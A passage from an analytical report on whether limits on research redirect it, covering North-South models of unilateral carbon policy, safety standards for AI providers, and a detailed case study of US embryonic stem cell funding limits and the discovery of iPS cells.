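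Which model fits better probably depends on the specialist. A bank with a reputation to protect might correct an unsafe AI model without being told to, whereas a small app developer might not know how. Neither theoretical model has been tested against data on real companies. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result is reassuring only about everyday failures such as toxic language or bad advice.

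Tsoy still finds a reason to regulate the provider, which may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the value that this work creates for the firms. A standard for the provider alone never lowers final safety in Tsoy's model, and it raises safety slightly in an example from Laufer and colleagues. A limit that leaves out the provider is also unlikely to redirect research on training methods. A company that supplies a chatbot to a hospital can filter its answers, but only the provider can change how it trains the underlying model. However, an overly strict limit on the provider could make it leave the market.

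### When the limit covers only some countries

Economists who study this problem usually divide the world into a "North" that adopts a limit and a "South" that does not. Acemoglu and colleagues briefly considered such a world in an early version of their model, and found that action by the North alone might be enough if the clean and dirty inputs were close substitutes. *The environment and directed technical change in a North-South model* sets out the conditions more fully. A combination of carbon taxes and clean research subsidies in the North can prevent the worst disasters if:

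- the two inputs are substitutes in both regions
- the regions do not trade with each other
- the South copies technologies that the North invents.

Under these conditions, the North's research makes clean technology good enough for the South to prefer it, but trade can prevent this. When the North restricts dirty production, the South can specialise in it and sell to the North. Southern firms then have no use for clean technology, so they stop copying it.

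In the model in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technical Change in a Global Economy* (Hemous, 2013), the South does its own research. Suppose each region makes 50 units of polluting goods, such as chemicals and metals, and a carbon tax in the North moves 20 of those units to the South. The South now makes 70 units, so its market for better production technology is 40% larger. If its dirty technology is more advanced than its clean technology, most of the extra research improves the dirty technology. Because research builds on earlier work, the South's research is then harder to redirect later.

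A carbon tax in the North alone can shift both production and research to the South, leaving the world worse off than if the North had done nothing. Hemous finds that such a tax can bring an environmental disaster closer if the South already has an advantage in polluting goods.

Estimates of how much pollution moves to other countries vary widely. Hemous cites a simulation by Elliott and colleagues in which 20% of a cut in emissions by richer countries reappears elsewhere, or 10% if those countries also tax imports. Hemous also cites a study by Aichele and Felbermayr, which found that countries with commitments under the Kyoto climate treaty cut their domestic emissions by about 7%. The emissions from what those countries consumed did not change, which suggests that imports made up the difference.

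Hemous finds that the North can still succeed alone with a temporary combination of clean research subsidies and a trade tax. The subsidies improve clean technology, and the trade tax keeps enough polluting industry in the North to use it. Eventually the North can make those goods cleanly and more competitively, and the South moves into other industries. This works only if the environment is in good enough condition to survive the transition. Subsidies alone may not be enough, because under free trade the South can specialise completely in polluting goods and put all its research into them.

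The South may also switch to clean technology without any limit of its own. If knowledge crosses borders, Southern researchers can build on the North's clean technology, and Hemous finds that they may do so even while the South continues to specialise in polluting goods. In *Green Innovation and Economic Growth in a North-South Model*, Witajewski-Baltvilks and Fischer (2018) instead emphasise that clean markets grow in value once the North has switched, which gives technology firms elsewhere a reason to follow.

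These arguments are weaker if most of the world's research happens outside the countries with the limit. Van den Bijgaart (2015), in *The Unilateral Implementation of a Sustainable Growth Path with Directed Technical Change*, concludes that those countries would then have to move clean production abroad to give the leading researchers there a reason to improve it. This is the opposite of Hemous's advice to build up clean production at home.

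AI development can relocate more easily than chemical or metal production. Companies can sell access to a model across borders almost instantly, so the "no trade" condition fails. Distillation makes models easy to copy, but people can copy models from the restricted path as easily as models from the permitted one. The closest equivalent to a trade tax is a rule on what companies may sell. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent, for example, covers any such system on the European market, wherever its developer is based. A rule that restricted only how European laboratories train models would give foreign developers an advantage.

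### Conditions for each failure

| Failure | More likely when | Less likely when |
|---|---|---|
| The limit pushes research onto a path that is just as harmful | The permitted path is new and people can learn about its harms only through wide use | A safe alternative exists or early testing can reveal harms |
| A weak standard lowers safety | It covers only specialists who would not otherwise make up for an unsafe model | It also covers the creator |
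| Restricted work moves abroad and grows | Foreign producers can sell freely to the countries with the limit and already lead on the restricted path | The limit also covers imports, and the permitted path is good enough for others to copy |

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Extending a standard to the creators of general-purpose models keeps specialists from carrying the whole burden, but those creators may be able to move abroad more easily than a local hospital supplier. Waiting for test results reduces the risk of choosing a harmful path, but it gives developers in other countries time to get ahead. A government acting alone therefore has more reason to control what companies may sell in its market and to fund research on the permitted path than one acting with every other country where the work could take place.

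## What happened to embryonic stem cell research under the US funding limits?

Under the US funding limits, the country's embryonic stem cell research fell well behind for about three years and then mostly recovered. Scientists found other money and foreign partners, and many could carry on with cells that the government still paid them to study. Because the limits left scientists free to turn to other funders, states and countries, this case is a good test of what happens when one government acts alone to limit research.

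### What the limits allowed

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's 200 or so cell types. Scientists hoped to use them to study early development and to replace damaged tissue. In 1998, James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, but the cells can then keep dividing in the laboratory as a "cell line" that many research groups share. The US has had separate funding limits on destroying embryos and on using the resulting lines.

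The limit on destroying embryos is the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress passed in 1995 and has renewed every year since in its health spending law. It bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them. It doesn't apply to private money, so Thomson used funds from Geron, a biotechnology company. Both chambers kept the amendment in their bills for fiscal 2026, according to ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a guide from a Southern Baptist policy group.

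In January 1999, a government lawyer advised that the amendment did not cover research on existing lines, because the cells are not embryos. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began taking applications in August 2000. But it made no grants before President Clinton left office, as The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding* recounts.

President George W. Bush announced on 9 August 2001 that federal money could pay for research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. He reasoned that the embryos used to create those lines were already dead, whereas funding research on newer lines would encourage people to destroy more. President Obama revoked the policy in March 2009. NIH then agreed to fund research on newer lines if the embryos were left over from fertility treatment and the donors had given informed consent.

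| Type of work | Federal money, August 2001 to March 2009 | Federal money under the July 2009 rules | Private or state money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving a new line from an embryo | No | No | Yes |
| Research on a line that existed by 9 August 2001 | Yes | Yes, if the line met the ethical rules | Yes |
| Research on a newer line | No | Yes, if the line met the ethical rules | Yes |

The first row reflects Dickey-Wicker and the last row the 2001 policy. Neither made any research illegal, although Louisiana had its own ban. Federal policy tightened again in January, when NIH (2026) paused new submissions to its list of approved lines and asked for comments on how to rely less on embryonic stem cells.

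The 2001 policy limited funding only compared with what scientists had expected. It brought the first federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells, worth about $24 million in 2005, according to Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) in *Growing Stem Cells*. But it excluded newer lines, which the rules of 2000 would have covered. Only 21 of the 78 approved lines were fit for research, according to figures cited by Moon and Cho (2014) in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*. Most had been in contact with mouse cells, which made them less valuable for treating patients. Scientists who wanted to study newer lines with private money and keep a federal grant for the old ones had to run two physically separate laboratories.

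### A sharp fall and a recovery

Furman and colleagues used citations to estimate the policy's effect. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list that NIH published two months before Bush's announcement, and counted how many papers cited them each year up to 2007. Scientists normally cite the work they build on, so these counts track follow-on research.

The researchers mainly compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off chosen genes. RNA interference was also a US breakthrough from 1998 and caused similar excitement, but the policy did not affect it. The researchers used difference-in-differences to estimate the expected level of US stem cell research from the US trend in RNA interference relative to other countries.

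On this measure, US output was 35% to 40% below the expected level over the whole period, and the shortfall was largest in the first three years. The researchers repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups, papers from the same issues of the same journals and research on adult or animal stem cells. The table shows how far US output was above or below the expected level for each comparison group.

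| Years | Compared with RNA interference | Compared with papers in the same journals | Compared with other stem cell research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% | −37% | −28% (not statistically significant) |
| 2002–03 | −59% | −46% | −36% |
| 2004–07 | −29% | −23% | +5% (not statistically significant) |

By 2007, the gap with RNA interference had narrowed to about 21%, and was no longer statistically significant.

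The August 2001 announcement can't explain most of that year's drop, because a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. But US output was already about 36% below the expected level in 1999, before recovering in 2000. There were few papers in those years, so the 1999 shortfall may be chance, though it leaves some doubt about whether the two fields were following the same trend before the policy.

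Furman and colleagues put less trust in the comparison with other stem cell research, because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could easily have switched to adult or animal ones. Such a switch would have raised US output in the comparison field and made the gap between the two fields look larger, but the gap was smaller than in the comparison with RNA interference. This is evidence against a large shift to other stem cells, though it isn't decisive, because US research on those cells may have been falling behind for unrelated reasons.

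Scientists with the most resources recovered first. Output from the top 25 US universities was about 33% below the expected level on average, compared with 46% at other US institutions, and had almost fully recovered soon after 2003. The top universities found it easier to attract private donors. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million by 2006, and several of its scientists ran separate laboratories to comply with the rules. The number of papers that US scientists wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number with only US authors fell further.

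### Why other studies found no overall loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of US research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and credited each to its authors' countries. The US share was 34%, the same as its share of RNA interference research and above its 29% share of other stem cell research in those years.

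Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found that the US share of papers was steady, at 41.2% in 2002–06 and 41.6% in 2007–11. They counted only papers that reported experiments with the cells.

Differences in timing help reconcile these results with Furman and colleagues'. The field grew so fast that a total for the whole decade mostly reflects its later years. Löser and colleagues found 31 papers worldwide in 2003, including 14 from the US, and about 430 worldwide in 2011. Even if the policy had halved US output in 2003, adding the missing 14 papers would raise the US share for 2002–11 only from 41.5% to 41.9%. Löser and colleagues' comparison also begins after the policy did, so it could miss a fall that had already happened.

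The studies also measure different things. A paper can cite Thomson's work without using human embryonic stem cells, so Furman and colleagues' counts include a wider range of research. But the counts may miss new lines of work that don't build on the 16 founding papers.

Löser and colleagues object to Furman and colleagues' use of RNA interference as the comparison field, because any molecular biologist could take it up, whereas embryonic stem cells were scarce and hard to keep alive. But Furman and colleagues compare the US with other countries within each field, so the ease of taking up RNA interference would bias their estimate only if it helped US laboratories more than foreign ones. Moon and Cho used the same comparison field but counted stem cell papers by keyword. They found that the US share of embryonic stem cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–08, while its share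 of RNA interference papers fell from 47% to 34%. However, the 22% figure is based on only 14 US papers.

Furman and colleagues reached different conclusions from Vakili and colleagues, but both groups found a clear early lag, a recovery by the middle of the decade and a turn towards foreign partners. The size of the early lag is uncertain.

### The effect on new cell lines

Moon and Cho suspected that national totals hid a larger effect on the work the limits targeted most directly. They sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by topic and looked separately at those on deriving new stem cell lines.

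| Period | US papers on deriving lines | US share of work on deriving lines | US share of all human embryonic stem cell research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| 2002–05 | 5 | 14% | 30% |
| 2006–08 | 30 | 27% | 31% |

The US share of work on deriving stem cell lines almost halved after 2001, while its share of the whole field grew. China, South Korea and the UK increased their shares of derivation work in the same years. These numbers are very small, though. If the US had matched its overall share in 2002–05, it would have published about 11 of these papers instead of five. Moon and Cho also identified the papers with search terms such as "in vitro fertilization", which may have picked up some that were not about deriving lines.

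Some researchers attribute the fall in the US share of this research to the 2001 policy, but the Dickey-Wicker Amendment had already barred federal money for deriving stem cell lines for several years. The 2001 policy probably had an indirect effect, because US scientists had less reason to derive new lines that they couldn't use in federally funded research. The US share recovered before Obama revoked the policy, which suggests that other money and foreign partners were enough to revive the work.

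Foreign partners mattered most in research on deriving stem cell lines. About 70% of US papers on this subject had foreign co-authors, compared with 37% of papers on how stem cells develop into specialised cells, a subject that federal grants could support. The foreign partners on derivation papers also tended to come from countries with more permissive rules than the US.

### The effect on companies

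The limits may also have affected companies that used university research, even though companies could still spend their own money freely. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, studied projects to develop cell therapies, which treat patients with living cells. The number of new US projects fell from 26 in 2002 to 10 in 2005 while the number elsewhere rose from 5 to 24, but the US was ahead again by 2006.

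US projects that began in 2001–03 were also more likely to fail than foreign ones. After adjusting for differences between projects and firms, Huang and Jong estimated failure rates of 94% for the US projects and 82% for the foreign ones. They found no such gap for projects that began before 2001, and US projects did slightly better than foreign ones in 2004–08.

This is weak evidence about the stem cell policy. The 2001–03 group contained only 52 US projects and 27 foreign ones, and about four of each had not failed. Cell therapy also covers much more than embryonic stem cells. More than a third of the US projects from 1997 to 2011 used patients' own cells, which the policy did not restrict. Huang and Jong think the policy's effects spread to the wider industry, perhaps because it discouraged investors. But a general downturn in US biotechnology investment could have produced a similar pattern.

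### Delay, relocation and other money

No study measures how much of the affected work was delayed, moved or funded another way, but the evidence gives a rough idea of each.

The limits probably delayed US research by between one and three years' worth of work. If each year's expected output counts equally, the shortfalls in Furman and colleagues' results for 2001–07 add up to nearly three years of work compared with RNA interference, and less than one compared with other stem cell research. Both figures may overstate the loss if work moved abroad, because foreign output was the benchmark. Neither figure measures how much later any treatment arrived, because scientists everywhere could build on foreign results.

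Many scientists did not need to change much. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* describes how research groups around the world relied on a few early lines, especially Thomson's. The 2001 policy allowed federal grants for research on these lines, so an American with a grant could use the same cells as most foreign competitors. Löser and colleagues found this reliance on old lines in countries with all kinds of stem cell policy and argue that popular lines simply attract more users, though some researchers blame the US policy.

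Researchers who wanted to use newer stem cell lines needed nonfederal funding. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after 2001. State governments then added much more. California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research in 2004, and Vakili and colleagues report that the states together provided $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research in 2007. NIH spent $88 million on it in 2008. Some of the state money was a response to the federal limit, so the limit may have increased total American spending on the research it was meant to discourage.

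State money can't have started the recovery, however, because US output began to rebound in 2004 and no state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005. State funding seems to have sustained the recovery and changed where the work took place. From about 2007, publications rose steeply in the five states that had started funding early and fell in states that never funded the research. California accounted for 30% of US papers and Massachusetts for 12%.

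As far as the evidence shows, research moved abroad more through partnerships than through emigration. In 2002–10, US embryonic stem cell scientists worked with colleagues from countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues from countries with constraints. In other stem cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was 1.5. Huang and Jong cite studies by Levine and others in which some researchers left for states and countries with better funding, but they do not say how many left.

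Vakili and colleagues quote a study in which McMahon interviewed people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several said their countries had entered the field partly because the US and others were reluctant to pursue it. Research can shift abroad in this way without any scientists moving, because new groups do the work. But Furman and colleagues found no clear rise in embryonic stem cell research relative to RNA interference after 2001, so their results do not show that foreign laboratories made up for the US loss.

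### How a ban compares with a funding condition

Some countries went further than the US and made embryonic stem cell research illegal. Austria, Ireland and Italy did not allow scientists to derive stem cell lines or use existing ones. Germany banned deriving lines but allowed research on some existing ones. Vakili and colleagues compared ten such "constrained" countries with the US and with 34 countries that had flexible rules. This table shows each group's share of publications from about 1999 to 2010.

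| | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The constrained countries' share of embryonic stem cell research was about 60% lower than their share of other stem cell research. The US had no such shortfall over the decade as a whole. We would expect this difference if researchers get around limits mainly by finding other funding, which doesn't help them against a legal ban.

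How countries are grouped is debatable. Vakili and colleagues class Japan as constrained, for example, but Moon and Cho class it as permissive. Leaving Japan out makes little difference, since the other constrained countries would still account for about 7% of embryonic stem cell research and 19% of other stem cell research.

A bigger problem is that this comparison does not track countries before and after they adopted a ban, so it can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of existing opposition to embryo research. Strict laws also did not stop the work completely. Löser and colleagues found that German output grew between 2007 and 2011, and Moon and Cho report that German scientists helped derive new lines through international partnerships.

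It is even harder to tell whether the bans redirected researchers. If the constrained countries had produced the same share of embryonic stem cell research as they did of other stem cell research, 28%, they would have published roughly 300 more papers on embryonic stem cells. Even if all that effort went into adult or animal cells instead, it would have added only about 0.5% to the 64,000 papers on other stem cells from those years, too little to show up in national shares.

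## Did limits on embryo research bring about reprogrammed stem cells?

Limits on embryo research probably gave scientists one reason to look for reprogrammed stem cells, but the US policy of 2001 did not start the search. Shinya Yamanaka, the Japanese scientist who first made the cells, set himself that goal around December 1999, some 20 months before President Bush announced the policy. Yamanaka also depended on what scientists elsewhere had learned from human embryonic stem cells. The limits may have encouraged other laboratories to adopt the new cells quickly.

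### How a skin cell becomes a stem cell

Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, but different genes are active in different types of cell. Proteins called transcription factors control which genes are active. To make induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, scientists give adult cells extra copies of the genes for a few of these proteins. After a few weeks, some of the cells return to a state much like that of embryonic stem cells. These reprogrammed cells are "pluripotent", meaning they can develop into almost any type of cell.

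In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency*, Yamanaka (2012) traces the idea of reprogramming cells to several earlier discoveries. In 1962, John Gurdon reported putting the nucleus of a tadpole's gut cell into a frog egg, which grew into an adult frog. The gut cell must still have had all the instructions for making a frog, and something in the egg must have reset them. Ian Wilmut's team did the same with a mammal when it cloned Dolly the sheep. Another group turned mouse connective tissue cells into muscle cells by activating a single gene. Finally, biologists learned to grow embryonic stem cells, first from mice in 1981 and then from humans in 1998, which was the only one of these steps that required human embryos.

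### From 24 genes to four

Yamanaka came to stem cells by accident, through a gene he discovered while studying cholesterol in San Francisco. The gene later turned out to be essential for pluripotency in mouse embryonic stem cells. In December 1999 he started his own laboratory at Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its long-term goal was to make cells like embryonic stem cells from ordinary body cells, which he thought might take 10, 20 or 30 years, or longer.

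He guessed that the genes he needed were active mainly in eggs and embryonic stem cells. His team used public databases to compare the active genes in mouse embryonic stem cells with those in other tissues, then studied the most promising genes. By 2004 the team had 24 candidates, including some that other groups had identified.

The team tested them on cells from mice it had bred for an earlier experiment. In these mice, the team had replaced a gene active only in embryonic stem cells and early embryos with one that protects cells from a toxic drug. Ordinary cells from the mice die when exposed to the drug. A cell that returned to an embryonic state would switch on the protective gene and survive.

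Kazutoshi Takahashi, a member of the laboratory, first added the 24 genes one at a time, and no cells survived. He then added all 24 together, partly as practice for a larger experiment, and four weeks later he had several living colonies. Yamanaka suspected that stray embryonic stem cells had got into the dish and asked Takahashi to repeat the experiment many times, and it worked every time.

There are more than 16 million ways to combine 24 genes, far too many to test, so Takahashi left out one gene at a time. No colonies formed when he left out Oct3/4 or Klf4, only a few formed without Sox2, and those that formed without c-Myc had the wrong shape. Leaving out any of the other 20 made little difference. Those four genes together were enough to reprogram the cells.

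Yamanaka's team published the result for mouse cells in 2006 and for human cells in 2007. James Thomson's group in Wisconsin, which had isolated the first human embryonic stem cells, also announced reprogrammed human cells in November 2007. One of Yamanaka's four genes, c-Myc, can cause cancer, but by 2012 scientists had found safer genes to replace it.

### How much credit the limits deserve

Yamanaka's account supports the view that ethical limits encouraged the discovery. Japan did not allow him to use human embryonic stem cells, which he calls "a distant and forbidden world". He also says his cells would overcome two obstacles to new treatments, one of which was the use of human embryos.

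The other obstacle was immune rejection. A patient's body may attack cells from someone else's embryo, but it is less likely to attack cells made from the patient's own skin. Yamanaka also thought it unwise for his small new laboratory to compete with the many laboratories, some of them famous, that were already trying to turn embryonic stem cells into heart or nerve cells. Both reasons would have applied even if Japan had placed no limits on embryo research.

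The limits also did not redirect Yamanaka in the strict sense of moving him off the restricted path. He studied mouse embryonic stem cells both before and after he set his goal. At most, the limits influenced what he tried to achieve with that knowledge. Even this influence is hard to separate from that of the moral objection behind the limits. If Japanese law had allowed the research, some patients would still have refused a treatment that came from an embryo, so a substitute would still have been valuable.

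The case for crediting US policy is much weaker. In December 1999, the US government was moving towards funding research on embryonic stem cells. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment was already in force, but Yamanaka does not mention US funding rules among his reasons.

The discovery might also have come at about the same time without any limits. Cloning had already shown that reprogramming was possible, and the gene databases Yamanaka used had just become available. Two groups announced human iPS cells in the same month, which suggests that the human version, at least, did not depend on one laboratory. This is weaker evidence about the original mouse discovery, because Thomson's group could have learned from those 2006 results. With only one discovery to study, nobody can estimate how many years the limits saved, if they saved any.

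### A substitute that needed the restricted research

Yamanaka's lecture also contains a strong argument against a complete ban. Scientists took 17 years to get from mouse embryonic stem cells to human ones, partly because the two look different and need different conditions to grow. With iPS cells, the same step took about a year, because research on human embryonic stem cells had already shown how to grow human pluripotent cells and what they should look like. Without that research, Yamanaka says, his team "could have never generated human iPS cells".

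If every country had banned research on human embryonic stem cells before 1998, Yamanaka could still have made the reprogrammed mouse cells, since rules on human embryos don't cover mice. But anyone who then tried the method on human skin would have had to work out the growing conditions from scratch. They might have thrown away successful cells because those cells didn't look like the mouse ones.

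A worldwide ban on human embryo research would more likely have delayed human iPS cells than prevented them, though the delay could have been long. Thomson had grown embryonic stem cells from monkeys in 1995, and biologists had obtained pluripotent cells from certain tumours even earlier, so researchers had other clues to follow.

In practice, the limits had gaps. Yamanaka could not use human embryonic stem cells in Japan, but Thomson could isolate them in Wisconsin with private money and publish his method. Yamanaka therefore had a reason to look for a substitute and the knowledge he needed to make one. A worldwide ban would have given him a stronger reason to look but left him without much of that knowledge.

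A ban on a type of AI model could create the same problem. Researchers may need to compare a safer design with a model of the banned type to show that the safer design does the same job. Lawmakers could exempt such comparisons, but that would allow some of the work they wanted to stop.

### Did the discovery vindicate Bush?

The announcements of November 2007 started an argument about whether Bush's policy had been right. Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who had served on Bush's bioethics council, wrote in The Irish Times that events had "thoroughly vindicated" the president. He praised Bush for insisting on a moral line, although he would have drawn it to let scientists use embryos left over from fertility treatment but not create embryos for research.

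Krauthammer also claimed that the policy had helped bring about the discovery. Thomson had said that if embryonic stem cell research did not make someone "at least a little bit uncomfortable", they had not thought about it enough. Krauthammer thought this discomfort, which Bush had made the whole country face, helped lead Thomson and others to an alternative. He added that the bioethics council had recommended supporting research on turning adult cells back into stem cells.

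Jay Lefkowitz, who had advised Bush on the policy in the White House, was more cautious in *Stem Cells and the President* (Commentary, January 2008). He thought the discovery appeared to have both vindicated the policy and made it out of date, but he accepted that nobody yet knew whether the policy had pushed scientists towards the new method. He was wrong to call the advance "unthinkable in 2001", because Yamanaka's laboratory was already working towards it.

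Thomson rejected the claim that the discovery vindicated the limits. In *Standing in the Way of Stem Cell Research*, he and Leshner called it a breakthrough "achieved despite political restrictions". They pointed out that both teams had depended entirely on earlier research with embryonic stem cells, and warned that it was too early to know whether the new cells would be as useful. Thomson could feel uneasy about using embryos and still think that the funding limits had slowed his field.

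The two sides were partly answering different questions. People who believe it is wrong to destroy embryos would think the limit right even if no substitute had ever appeared. On whether US policy led to the breakthrough, the dates favour Leshner and Thomson. Krauthammer's broader claim, that moral unease encouraged the search, fits Yamanaka's account, but Yamanaka was responding to the situation in Japan.

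### Did the limits speed up adoption?

Some scientists switched to reprogramming simply because it was better. Lefkowitz reports that Wilmut gave up plans to make stem cells by cloning once he knew about the new method, although British law allowed him to continue.

Christopher Scott of Stanford University and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in more than 2,000 papers published between 2007 and 2010. They found that annual papers on human iPS cells rose from 2 in 2007 to 158 in 2010 (reported in Conger, 2011, *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS cell research*). Research on human embryonic stem cells had grown more slowly, from the first paper in 1999 to 12 in 2001. Scott and colleagues accept that experience with embryonic cells made iPS cells easier to adopt, but they attribute the difference mainly to policy, because scientists wanted an alternative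 to research that was politically controversial and might lose its funding.

This explanation is plausible, since the US limits on embryo research did not apply to iPS cells, while no American could get a federal grant to study human embryonic stem cells in 1999 and 2000. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of policy. It covers three years for one type of cell and two for the other, and iPS cells had practical advantages, such as that they could be made from just a skin sample. The number of iPS papers also grew from 15 in 2008 to 158 in 2010, although President Obama relaxed the funding rules in March 2009.

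Fear of future limits may explain some of that growth. In August 2009, opponents of embryonic stem cell research sued to stop its federal funding, and a year later a judge temporarily blocked the money. Scott and colleagues describe established researchers rushing to protect themselves by taking up iPS cells as well. The ruling came too late to explain most of the 2010 papers, but the lawsuit may have worried scientists earlier. Comparing countries would be a better test. If limits speed up adoption, scientists in countries with strict embryo laws should have taken up iPS cells faster than similar scientists elsewhere.

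Scott and colleagues also found that most scientists were adding iPS cells to their work without giving up embryonic ones:

| Papers on human iPS cells | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Also used human embryonic stem cells | 3 | 98 |
| Did not use them | 12 | 60 |
| Share that used both | 20% | 62% |

Among the senior scientists who published on iPS cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 used both iPS and embryonic stem cells, and only 14 used iPS cells alone. Many compared the two to see whether the new cells behaved like embryonic ones.

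In economic terms, the two types of cell were complements for much of this research, even though people hoped one would eventually replace the other in treatment. A limit on embryonic cells at that stage would have held back iPS research too. Scott and colleagues concluded this and warned against cutting the funding. Their figures support the conclusion for 2010, when the science was new, but not necessarily for later years.

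Embryonic and iPS cells may since have become closer substitutes. NIH reports that its support for research on human embryonic stem cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while its support for human iPS cell research has risen steadily. The International Society for Stem Cell Research still describes embryonic cells as the "gold standard" for checking other pluripotent cells. A laboratory may therefore need fewer embryonic cells than before but still need some.

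### Treatments from each type of cell

By late 2026, iPS cell therapies had reached the market first, but only in Japan and with conditional approval. Embryonic stem cell therapies were in several late-stage trials.

| Condition | Source of the cells | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | iPS cells | Conditional approval in Japan in March 2026 |
| Severe heart failure | iPS cells | Conditional approval in Japan in March 2026 |
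| Parkinson's disease | Embryonic stem cells | Phase III trial |
| Type 1 diabetes | Embryonic stem cells | Phase III trial |
| Drug-resistant epilepsy | Embryonic stem cells | Phase III trial |

Amchepry, a Parkinson's treatment made from iPS cells, replaces the dopamine-producing brain cells that patients lose. *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson's* (Jackon, 2026) reports that only eligible patients within the Japanese health system can receive it. In early October, surgeons at Kyoto University Hospital treated the first patient since the approval. The woman, in her 50s, had returned to work by the end of the month, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*. One patient's recovery is little evidence of how well the treatment works. Full approval depends on confirming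 that it is safe and effective over the next seven years, according to the Greek news site Cretalive (2026).

The heart treatment consists of thin sheets of heart muscle cells. On 29 September, surgeons in Osaka attached three sheets to a patient's heart in the first operation to use the commercial product (News On Japan, *World's First iPS Cell Heart Surgery Performed in Osaka*). The team plans to treat 75 patients by 2033, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar 24.

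Conditional approval lets patients receive a treatment before there is firm evidence that it works, and some of these treatments fail. HeartSheet, an earlier heart treatment made from patients' own muscle cells, won conditional approval in Japan but never full approval. Tsukazaki (2026) recalls this failure in an article for the Japanese business magazine *Toyo Keizai* about public insurance cover for the new iPS products.

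Opponents of embryo research point out that embryonic stem cells have produced even less. In a comment to NIH, Snead and Kheriaty (2026) wrote that no treatment from these cells was fully approved or on the market anywhere as of April, 28 years after Thomson isolated them. This is fair evidence of how slowly the field has moved. But iPS treatments did not have full approval either, and Japan's willingness to approve treatments early helps explain why iPS treatments came first.

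The ISSCR lists three embryonic stem cell treatments in Phase III trials, normally the last and largest before approval. Supporters of embryonic stem cell research have also claimed vindication. In The Hastings Center's *Sweet Vindication for Stem Cell Research, and American Science*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno celebrates the successful treatment of a small group of people with severe type 1 diabetes. Doug Melton, a Harvard scientist with two diabetic children, developed the insulin-producing cells over about 25 years with support from the university and a private medical institute. If the treatment passes its final trial, patients will have it partly because of funders whom the federal limits did not cover.

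Yamanaka's hope of avoiding immune rejection has been hard to fully achieve. Making iPS cells for each patient is expensive and takes months, and a patient with a spinal injury may need the cells within weeks. By 2012 he was instead planning a bank of cells from donors with common tissue types. He estimated that 140 carefully chosen donors could match up to 90% of Japan's population.

Many laboratories use iPS cells to study diseases and test drugs, without putting them into patients. Yamanaka thought in 2012 that this would be their most important use. A scientist can take blood from someone with a nerve disease, turn some of the blood cells into nerve cells with the same genes, and look for drugs that help the nerve cells. iPS cells have a clear advantage over most embryonic cells here, because the scientist can choose a patient whose disease is already known.

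### US funding decisions in 2026

In January 2026, the US government began to tighten its limits again, this time when substitutes already existed. On 22 January, NIH (2026) stopped funding research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions, which had been part of 77 projects in fiscal 2024. The next day its parent department, HHS (2026), announced the same rule for all the research it funds. *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, reports that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, followed in October with a ban that is due to expire in two years. The NIH rule still allows tissue from miscarriages and, as Newswav's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* reports, cell lines that scientists made from fetal cells years ago.

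In *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research to Accelerate Biomedical Innovation*, NIH director Bhattacharya justified the decision by citing a steady decline in the use of fetal tissue and the growing number of alternatives, including computer models and organoids (small pieces of lab-grown tissue that resemble organs).

The decline is weak evidence that scientists no longer needed the tissue, because it began in 2019, when the first Trump administration stopped NIH's own scientists from using fetal tissue and made grants for research with it harder to get. The decline continued after the Biden administration lifted those limits, which fits NIH's explanation better. But some scientists may have stayed away because they expected the limits to return.

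Scientists who use fetal tissue say that the alternatives can't fully replace it. The law firm Ropes & Gray's summary *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) cites their view that tissue from other sources is often unsuitable and that fetal tissue's complexity is hard to reproduce. Anita Bhattacharyya, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who works with iPS cells, had hoped to apply for a grant to study fetal tissue. She told ABC News (2026) that losing this funding could affect her future work. Her case suggests that research with a substitute can still depend on restricted material nearly 20 years after scientists developed the substitute.

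The pause on adding embryonic stem cell lines to NIH's approved list, which also began in January, has probably had less effect so far. Scientists can still use federal grants to study the 503 lines on the list, and NIH had not added a new one since December 2023. The pause is barely a binding limit because few people were asking for new lines to be added.

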